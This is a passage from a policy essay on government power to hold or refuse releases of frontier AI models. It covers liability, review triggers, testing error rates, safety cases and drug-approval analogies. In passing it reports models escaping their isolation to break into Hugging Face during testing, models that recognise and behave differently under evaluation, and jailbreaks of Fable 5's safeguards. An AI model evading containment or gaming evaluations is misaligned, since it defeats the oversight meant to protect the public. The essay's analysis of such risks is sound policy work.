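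Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They named three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and a model's abilities can spread quickly. They considered licensing as one of several options. Their case depended on future models, because they judged that the models of the time did not yet seem to pose severe risks of this kind.

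Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if no less restrictive measure would work about as well. A critic can therefore reject a premise or propose such a measure.

### Severe harm and late correction

The first premise has the most support in computer security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal security test with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The evidence for other catastrophes is weaker. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left US think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting but accepts that catastrophic harm is still theoretical.

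Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that such abilities call for restrictions on release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that for years automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had the advantage because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill that a model can't supply.

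The comparison with older tools is only partly reassuring. A person usually has to turn the flaws those tools find into a break-in, whereas OpenAI's models carried out the intrusion themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers had the advantage for a time in earlier transitions, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended today. An attacker can use a new model at once, while a hospital may need months to fix its systems. The first premise is therefore well supported for cyberattacks but still mostly a forecast for biological weapons.

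Severe harm justifies a threshold only if developers cannot always correct it in time. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within an evening, and the exposure calculation showed that rapid spread alone adds little to the case for review. But switching off a model does not recover stolen data or contain a pathogen. Someone also has to notice the problem first, and criminals whom a model is helping have good reason not to report it, unlike customers who find mistakes in their work.

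So the second premise holds for severe harm that is hidden or irreversible, and for serious dangers in open-weight models. It doesn't hold for most faults in hosted models, which the developer can fix after release.

### When lawsuits are not enough

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. If that reason were strong enough, no official would need to examine the model. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

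Limited assets and escaped lawsuits both weaken a company's incentive to be careful. If an accident does harm H, the company has assets A, and victims win compensation with probability q, the company can expect an accident to cost it:

q × min(H, A)

Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion in harm, the company has $20 billion, and victims have an even chance of winning in court. If the accident happens, the company can expect to pay $10 billion, a tenth of the harm. A $200 million safety measure that cuts the chance of the accident by one percentage point would save the public $1 billion on average but the company only $100 million, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it.

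Whether frontier developers could pay depends on the company and the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that. Several start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise money from investors after the disaster. These judgements use finances from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups have grown since.

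Some harms, however, would cost more than any company could pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills one million people. Even at $1 million per death, the damages would come to $1 trillion, fifty times the amount Trout considered. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to keep it from getting worse.

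Victims of misuse would also find it hard to sue the developer. The hacker is the obvious wrongdoer, may have used several models, and is unlikely to say which. Liability should work better for accidents like the breach of Hugging Face, which are easier to trace to a developer.

On the other hand, a developer knows its own model better than officials do, which is a reason to favour liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that a regulator who lacks knowledge of a risk will not reduce it by the right amount either. But governments know some things that developers don't, such as classified intelligence about likely attackers, and their testers can compare models from rival companies.

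Liability is also cheaper to administer, since courts act only after harm, while a review office must also examine harmless models. But the office would still be cheap, because there are only a few frontier models a year. Sexton proposes at least $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, up from $15 million. The delay to users is probably a bigger drawback than the expense of running the office.

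Existing penalties and insurance do little to strengthen these incentives. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53 limits financial penalties to $1 million, which is a trivial sum for a large developer. Insurers could demand precautions in return for cover, but many are excluding AI risks instead. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

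Supporters of liability propose punitive damages as an answer to the bankruptcy problem. If a small accident showed that a developer had risked a catastrophe, a court could make it pay for that risk while it still had the money. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, replies that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts would also have to find small accidents that indicate the larger risk, and there may not be many. An essay from LawAI, a legal research institute, whose author wants liability at the centre of AI governance, accepts that lawsuits are also a poor way to get companies to produce safety research that benefits everyone.

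Trout thinks the race for market share distorts developers' decisions more than a lack of assets does, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. Trout works for an AI insurance company and is offering an intuition, but it's plausible. A company that delays a model on its own may lose customers to its rivals, and a rule that binds every developer reduces that risk.

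Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best. His analysis therefore supports adding regulation for catastrophic misuse and keeping lawsuits for other harms they can address. It doesn't show that regulation has to come before release. Inspectors could enforce a security standard after release, so the case for acting earlier depends on what a review before release can find.

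### What a review can find, and who should judge it

The Fable 5 case supports both sides. The government's tests before launch missed the jailbreak that apparently led officials to restrict the model three days after launch. But once Anthropic and the government focused on the technique, they had a classifier against it within about two weeks. The same work before launch could have spared customers the shutdown, if anyone had known to test for that technique.

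Better testers might still miss a lot, because a model's abilities depend on how people use it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a modest model can become much more capable when users let it attempt a problem many times or connect it to tools and memory. Reviewers can try only some of these arrangements, and somebody may invent a better one soon after release. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) warns that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing.

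The fourth premise is the least secure of the five. A review can be useful even if it misses some problems, but its error rates determine how much delay is justified. It can also give defenders time to repair the systems that the model could attack, even if it finds no fault in the model. The commentator Zvi notes in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that CAISI's tests had not appreciably slowed releases, but the tests carried no consequences then. A developer that could lose its launch would argue over the results, and officials who could be blamed for a disaster would want more time.

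The fifth is easier to defend. As LawAI's essay observes, developers and their customers get most of the benefit of a new model, while other people bear most of the risk. Even OpenAI wants governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment.

But officials also have their own interests. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that controls a developer's access to revenue can extract concessions. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities, as harshly as Fable, or whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after their falling-out over military work. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the government's power to switch off the model needed rules, and that the model itself "was never the thing that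 needed governing".

These are good reasons not to give one politician the final word, but they don't make the developer impartial. The premise requires only a second judgement that the developer cannot overrule, which an independent body applying published criteria could provide. Private auditors are one possibility, though Sexton admits they could become rubber stamps because the companies they audit would pay them.

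### Alternatives to a veto

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier but rejects indefinite efforts to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. The first model with a given ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Often within a couple of years, a laptop with a high-end gaming chip can do the same. Officials can monitor the few companies at the frontier, but keeping a given ability out of everyone's reach would require more and more surveillance.

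Toner calls the time before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She says defenders should use it to secure critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She favours short delays that lengthen the buffer, but does not discuss whether a government should be able to veto a release. She limits her argument to misuse, because she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

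Early access for defenders is the most attractive alternative to a veto, since no official has to decide whether a model is safe. Anthropic provided it voluntarily with Mythos Preview. But it works only if every leading developer does the same. If one company releases an equally capable model to everyone on the first day, the others' restraint achieves little.

A law could prevent this with a fixed waiting period. For example, it could require developers to give defenders every covered model 60 days before the public, then allow release regardless of what anyone had found. Officials could not refuse the model, but mandatory early access would still be a weak form of threshold, because the developer would have to meet a public condition before wide deployment. Somebody would also have to choose the defenders, and Zvi warns that well-connected companies would benefit most.

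In a staged release, the first users can find faults as well as prepare for attacks. This works well for accidents. A small trial of CrowdStrike's update, for example, would have exposed the crashes. It is less effective at revealing misuse, because vetted partners don't behave like criminals. And if the developer alone decides when to move to the next stage, it is again the sole judge.

Rules on how models are used handle many ordinary harms better than a decision before release. A bank regulator can forbid lenders to use an unfair model for loan decisions without delaying it for programmers and students. But criminals ignore such rules, so somebody has to enforce them on the servers where models run. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of running models and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly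 capable state running a model itself, and users who retrain a model can remove any controls built into it. For hosted models, good monitoring could still justify a shorter review before release.

Another approach is to regulate the developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers that accept private oversight gain protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models, but stay liable for harm from their own use of them. Rules on a company's general conduct can cover work that never leads to a release, and they don't require anyone to approve each model. But a company with sound procedures can still produce a dangerous model. Ball's proposal would also remove some of the lawsuits that Shavell would combine with regulation.

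Kapoor and Narayanan would invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, payments to people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for biological materials. These measures help whether an attacker uses a closed model, an open one or no AI at all. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also recommends more investment in adaptation, but as a complement to controls on models.

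It seems right to treat resilience and holds as complements, because resilience takes time to build and a hold can provide some of that time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many organisations to work together, which the US government is not known for managing well. They also accept that well-run voluntary evaluations before deployment could give defenders more time.

Critics object that stronger powers act on harm that has not happened, burden companies for what criminals might do, and often bypass normal lawmaking. Putting a threshold in a statute would answer only the last objection. Critics also challenge supporters to say where they would stop, whether at approval for every release, bans on open-weight models, or limits on where AI researchers can go. The five premises suggest a fairly narrow limit. They support a short hold on a model that could do severe harm that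 nobody could correct afterwards, and a refusal if the developer could reduce the danger but won't. They do not support a general licence for AI models.

### Open weights and internal use

Even a narrow threshold may achieve only a delay. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that, on December 3, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), found a longer gap in hacking ability.

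Suppose an authority holds a closed model for h months, and an open-weight model with the same abilities appears L months after the closed one was ready. The hold keeps those abilities from the public for whichever is shorter:

min(h, L) months

If rivals are six months behind, a one-month hold gains a full month, but a two-year refusal gains only six months. A long hold might lengthen the lag somewhat, because rivals could not train their own models on the closed model's answers.

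Authorities could apply the same threshold to open-weight models, but few dangerous ones would pass. In *Locked Down*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht explains that officials accepted Fable's return because its classifiers block dangerous requests, and that people who download a model can remove such safeguards. A country could refuse a foreign open-weight model but would struggle to stop its citizens from downloading it.

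The value of a few months' delay depends on the danger. Software companies can repair many flaws in that time, especially if they have the model that finds them. Some of the biological defences on Toner's list, such as a universal flu vaccine, would probably take years. In either case, the delay helps only if people use it to prepare.

A rule on public release also comes too late for dangers that arise inside the developer. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use the most advanced AI systems internally before anyone else has them. A release threshold would not have stopped the breach of Hugging Face, which happened during testing. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. After the recent containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of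 LawAI called for mandatory incident reports and greater visibility into internal deployments.

Holding a model back could even make this problem worse. The developer's staff could keep using it, perhaps to build its successor, while outsiders would have less chance to discover its faults. An authority worried about losing control of a model therefore needs a check before internal use, whether or not a launch is planned. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would partly meet this need. According to Sexton, it would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders restricting a model during development if an auditor reported an imminent catastrophic risk.

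A check at the release threshold would still come in time to address criminal misuse, because criminals cannot misuse a model until the developer gives them access, unless they steal it.

### Will governments intervene anyway?

Someone who rejects the five premises might still want a public threshold if the alternative is an improvised one. Leicht predicts that states will not tolerate private control of a technology that threatens their monopoly on violence. He expects officials to overreach repeatedly, partly back down after protests, and keep some new control each time. Zvi also thought intervention was mostly a matter of time, and blamed the ad hoc decisions that followed on the earlier failure to pass reasonable rules.

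Events in the United States in 2026 fit this prediction. Before any executive order, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to a press report relayed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The White House reportedly feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* observes that the industry soon faced reviews much like those under President Biden. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime", under an administration that had staunchly favoured innovation.

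Improvisation also caused harm. The June directive cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out, even though early access was supposed to help defenders. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) calls for an option between inaction and a shutdown.

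Still, governments sometimes give up such powers. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the US government once restricted encryption software, until court rulings and executive action lifted most of the controls. Leicht thinks AI is easier to control than encryption was, because it depends on large data centres, huge investments and the government's goodwill. That is true of the leading closed models but much less true of weights that people have already downloaded. The American evidence also comes from one administration over a few months. China and the EU had already created their powers through rules and legislation, which shows that governments want such powers but not that governments always improvise them.

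The same events are weaker evidence that a threshold is justified. The breach of Hugging Face is strong evidence of dangerous abilities, but it happened before release. The Fable dispute led to a better safeguard, but the withdrawal may have prevented very little harm if, as Anthropic maintains, rival models had the same ability.

A stated threshold would not necessarily stop officials from improvising either. The executive order's voluntary process did not stop Commerce from using export controls against Anthropic. A threshold makes decisions more predictable only if officials have to follow it too. Someone who agrees with Krikorian could therefore accept that governments will intervene and still want Congress to limit the off switch before creating any new power to hold models back.

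## Where to draw the line, and what evidence can support a refusal

Even an authority with power over only the most dangerous models needs a way to identify them. It has to choose a trigger for review that doesn't miss dangerous models, then decide how much evidence it needs to hold or refuse a model, so that it doesn't keep harmless ones off the market on poor evidence.

### Four kinds of trigger

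| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could avoid it | How it ages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Models from very large training runs | Smaller models that became capable in other ways | Build on an existing model, or use more computing power when the model runs | Quickly, as more models pass any fixed number |
| Developer size | Companies that can afford to comply | A dangerous model from a company with little revenue | Put the model in a separate company, if the rule ignores affiliates | Slowly |
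| Measured capability | Models that score highly on the chosen test | Dangers outside the test | Train the model to do badly on the test | Suddenly, once the best models reach the top score |
| Type of access | Each move to a wider group of users | Internal use and theft | Call thousands of customers "partners" | Slowly |

Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before there is a finished model to test. Outsiders have more trouble estimating it. Epoch AI, a research group, identified 33 models, released or announced by about mid-2025, that had probably passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and could not rule out that another 22 had too. It could make a high-precision estimate for only nine of the 33. Where developers disclosed too little, it often worked backwards from benchmark scores, which is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Three of the 33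 are video generators, so a huge training run does not always produce a model that could help a hacker.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that the compute used for frontier models has grown four to five times a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier falls tenfold behind in about a year and a half. They forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed California's threshold of 10^26.

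They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, which a small office could review. But developers would have to know the size of their rivals' training runs. An unreleased model could also drop out of scope when somebody else trained a larger one, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

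*Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to any change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

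Developers could still avoid the threshold if the number were changed. Ansari lists four ways to build a frontier-level model below it: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computing power each time the model runs. In one of his examples, an ability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts or reason for longer, which would put the model below both the European and the Californian thresholds. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a developer might also spread a large training run across small computing clusters that nobody monitors, so the authority might never learn that the total exceeded the threshold.

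Ansari concludes that compute is still useful as a pre-screen. That seems right if exceeding the threshold leads only to a quick test, because catching too many models then does little harm. It would do a great deal of harm if each model had to wait for a licence.

California's Senate Bill 53 also uses developer size, reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies some paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. The number of users, which the European Commission may consider when it designates a model, is a better guide to how far harm could spread, but nobody knows it before release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary"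 and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as update the cutoff.

Measured capability is the criterion most closely tied to the danger a model poses. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) argues that any legal definition of the frontier should ideally be based on it. The National Security Agency's classified benchmark measures hacking capability. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the test, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether a high score corresponds to a real danger. Tech Policy Press argues that this secrecy undermines public trust, and asks who gets to learn what the evaluations conclude.

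Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the agency's assessment, even though the rest of the scheme is voluntary. But the agency would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so a developer that declined to cooperate might learn only after release that its model was covered.

None of these triggers depends on who will use the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that capability thresholds define developers' duties but largely leave open who may obtain the capability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a rule based only on capability would treat them alike, even though only Fable was open to the public. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the US think tank IAPS, describes the earlier release of Mythos Preview to selected companies as "differential access". Access works best as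 a trigger when combined with a capability test. The test identifies which models need a decision, and the authority must make one each time such a model moves to a wider group of users.

### Capability, safeguards and added risk

A reviewer can ask what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how much it adds to what people can already get. These questions had different answers in the dispute over Fable 5.

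Officials had good reason to worry about Fable's capabilities. Fable's underlying model was at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the first model to complete both of the simulated attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses as tests. A reviewer who considered only capability would have restricted Fable and Mythos equally.

Whether Fable's safeguards held depends on whether a narrow jailbreak counts as a failure. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful ones. Before the launch, testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The technique that Amazon's researchers found was narrow.

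Anthropic argued that the stricter standard, which treats every jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal, would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because it suspects no developer can yet block every jailbreak. This objection is fair, but the looser standard offers only limited reassurance, since Anthropic also expects someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually.

Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The rating would depend on how much more an attacker could do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily people could obtain the technique. Officials could use such a scale to set a threshold in advance, but they would need their own experts to check it because it would be used to judge the companies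 writing it.

Safeguards can also replace a delay. Anthropic gave Fable a very broad filter for biology questions and narrowed it later. In its post on improving those safeguards, Anthropic explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Some biologists lost useful answers in the meantime, but everyone else could use the model.

The sharpest disagreement was over added risk. Anthropic found that weaker models could do what Fable had done for Amazon's researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert outside the company, judged that the technique had not unlocked the model's most potent abilities and that defenders need the abilities it did unlock. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. But officials felt that Amazon's findings were "proof" enough of a national security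 concern, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A senior White House official said export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

The two sides may have been answering different questions. Anthropic looked at what the technique had exposed. Officials may have reasoned that one jailbreak made a worse one more likely, and that the model was unusually dangerous. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about added risk, but the officials' concern about what a later jailbreak might expose remains.

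Added risk matters most for a refusal, because refusing a model that adds no risk protects nobody. Measuring added risk requires a careful choice of baseline. If ten models in a row are each 10% more capable than the one before, every step looks small, but the tenth is 2.6 times as capable as the original model. A reviewer can avoid overlooking this growth by comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date. It also matters whether the comparison model is hosted, because a government could switch off a hosted model along with the new one.

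Open-weight releases permanently raise the baseline, but only for the abilities they match. When the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model tied GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking based on users' preferences, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The tie is weak evidence about hacking ability, which the ranking does not measure.

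### How large the Mythos jump was

Any estimate of added risk also depends on how far ahead the new model is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and distinguished finding flaws in software from writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw.

To compare models on exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they relied on results from an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks. The gap appeared on newer, harder benchmarks. Under a legal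 trigger tied to one of the older tests, the two models would have counted as roughly equal.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 major organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In the code of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

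This fits Anthropic's account of the Fable dispute fairly well. Amazon's technique mostly got Fable to find vulnerabilities, where the evidence of a jump in skill is weakest. Fable also wrote one exploit. The evidence of a jump is strongest for exploit writing, but Anthropic says weaker models could write that exploit too.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a large improvement in attacks that take many steps. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute's researchers could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The model was therefore an advance, but the tests do not establish how much damage it could do to a well-protected bank.

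### What a positive test is worth

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 135 models, of which 40 are dangerous and 95 are harmless, and misses 10 dangerous ones. Although the test seems accurate, only about 30% of the models it flags are dangerous, because harmless models are so much more common.

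The reviewer then gives the flagged models a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the result is:

| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Passed the first test | 10 | 855 | About 1% |
| Failed the first test | 40 | 95 | About 30% |
| Failed both tests | 32 | 9.5 on average | About 77% |
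| Failed the first, passed the second | 8 | 85.5 on average | About 9% |

Each positive result multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 8, which is 80% divided by 10%. The odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 8 to 19 after one positive result, and reach 64 to 19 after two.

After a first positive result, there is a 30% chance that the model poses a severe danger, which is a good reason to hold its release. It is a much weaker reason to refuse the model, because refusing every model the first test flags would bar 95 harmless models to stop 40 dangerous ones. A hold only delays those 95 while the reviewer runs another test. Most models that test positive twice are dangerous, so refusing them is far easier to defend.

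About 9% of models that fail the first test but pass the second are dangerous, nearly twice the share among all models. If the danger is catastrophic, the reviewer might want a third test or stronger safeguards before admitting such a model. If no further test is possible and the release would be irreversible, refusing a model because it failed one test can still be right. Models that fail the first test include 40 dangerous ones for every 95 harmless ones, so refusing them does more good than harm if the harm from releasing a dangerous model is more than about 2.4 times the benefit of releasing a harmless one.

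The calculation fails if both tests make the same mistakes. For example, both might treat any working exploit as a sign of danger, even one that defenders would use to check a repair. If the second test repeated every mistake of the first, it would flag the same 135 models, and the dangerous share would stay at 30% while officials believed they had confirmed the result. If only half of the false alarms repeated automatically, the share would rise to about 38%, not 77%. Shared mistakes also hide dangerous models. An independent second test would catch 8 of the 10 that the first one missed, but if both tests left out the tools that make those models dangerous, the second would catch none. A second test should therefore use different methods and, preferably, different testers.

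A good trigger makes the first test more informative. If one in four of the models it selects is dangerous, a model that tests positive once has about a 73% chance of being dangerous.

Real reviewers will not know their error rates this precisely. If an office examined 15 models a year and one in 20 was dangerous, it would take more than 60 years to see 50 dangerous ones. It could learn its error rates sooner by running its tests on models whose dangers it already knows, such as versions without safeguards.

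In the Fable case, a positive result reported by Amazon apparently prompted the withdrawal, although Commerce says it relied on the government's own evaluation. Anthropic and the government did much of their review of Amazon's report while the model was offline. On the public evidence, a short hold with a stated end date would have suited the result better than an open-ended licence requirement.

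### Testing in 2026

Developers still do most of the testing. Before a major release, they may also invite private firms, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States to test the model. Access is improving, though reviewers still have only weeks. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its safeguards as well as its models, with company staff working alongside the testers.

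A test with few attempts can miss an ability that a model shows only some of the time. Epoch notes that Mythos Preview completed one of the UK's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, a tester who tries once will miss the ability 70% of the time, and one who tries ten times will miss it about 3% of the time. A well-funded attacker could make thousands of attempts. Models also often recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

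Testers also have to guess what people will do with a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues likewise see no rigorous science of AI evaluation yet. A clean result therefore means that particular testers did not find a danger with the time and access they had.

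### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Besides test scores, a developer can submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written safety cases for hazardous plants such as nuclear power stations.

Suppose the developer of the fictional model Heron wants to release it as a hosted service. The developer's main claim is that the release will not give criminals a significant new ability to break into computers. It could argue that Heron cannot carry out such attacks, that Heron's safeguards will stop criminals from using it for them, or that criminals can already do as much with other models. Each argument needs its own evidence. Tests of Heron without safeguards would support the first argument, but they would not show that the safeguards work.

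If a researcher finds a jailbreak, this structure lets the reviewer see which step it undermines and whether the rest of the argument still holds. A jailbreak would badly damage a case that relied on safeguards alone, but a case that also showed the model added little risk might survive. The main weakness is that the developer chooses the claims and the evidence, so even a long and careful document can omit a danger that nobody at the company considered. Outside testers need to look for such gaps themselves.

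The burden of proof determines what happens to a model when the evidence is inconclusive. The model stays off the market if the developer has to prove it is safe, but is allowed on if the authority has to prove it is dangerous. China mostly puts the burden on the developer, whose filing remains pending until officials are satisfied. The EU mostly puts it on the Commission, which has to justify restricting a model.

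There are good reasons to make the developer produce the evidence. It knows the model best, controls access to it and profits from the release. If the authority had to find all the evidence, a developer could improve its chances of approval by not looking for problems. But no developer can prove that a universal jailbreak does not exist, so requiring such proof would ban every capable model. The developer should instead have to meet an achievable standard, such as showing that independent testers with adequate time and access found no serious way past the safeguards.

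The authority's burden of proof should grow with the severity of its decision. One credible sign of severe danger can justify a short hold. To refuse a model whose developer has made a reasonable case, the authority should have independent confirmation of the danger and evidence that the model adds to what attackers can already do. Withdrawing a model should require at least as much evidence, because people already depend on it, although in an emergency the authority may have to suspend access first and confirm the danger afterwards. Open weights justify putting more of the burden on the developer, because the authority can lift a mistaken hold but cannot recall weights after their release.

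## What drug and aircraft approval show

The United States makes companies prove that new drugs and aircraft are safe before the public uses them. Both systems are decades old, so they offer evidence on the long-term effects of the power to refuse a product. Anthropic has called for regulation modelled on aviation, and *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval scheme for frontier AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses both systems to illustrate how such a scheme could work.

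| Part | New drug | New aircraft type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A plan to test a new drug on people or to sell it | A new design, or a major change to an approved one |
| Evidence | Laboratory studies, then controlled trials on patients | Analyses, ground tests and test flights |
| Decider | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates many checks to the manufacturer's employees |
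| Default on silence | The company may not sell the drug | Airlines may not fly the aircraft |
| Remedy | Refusal, new warnings or withdrawal | Refusal, compulsory repairs or grounding |
| Review | An FDA hearing and the federal courts | The National Transportation Safety Board or the federal courts |

Jones Day's *Filing Litigation to Challenge FDA Delays in NDA or BLA Review* (2025) explains that Congress gave the FDA a mandatory duty to act on applications, so a drug company still waiting for a decision can ask a court to order one. The court doesn't have to find that officials acted improperly. A law that only encouraged officials to act within a reasonable time would not give companies this right. A similar duty in Barland would make it harder for officials to block a model by not acting on its application.

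### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Before 1962, American drug law resembled Permitland's rule. A company filed evidence that its drug was safe and could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in about two dozen countries. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had been at the FDA for a month, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. She objected that the company had not tested the drug adequately. Without her objection, Merrell could have begun selling it in November.

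Kelsey's objections worked as a hold. While she waited for better evidence, doctors in Europe linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Its German maker took it off the market in November 1961, and Merrell dropped its application the following March. The hold protected Americans partly because other countries had already admitted the drug and discovered the danger. If every country had waited, officials would have had to discover the danger through tests.

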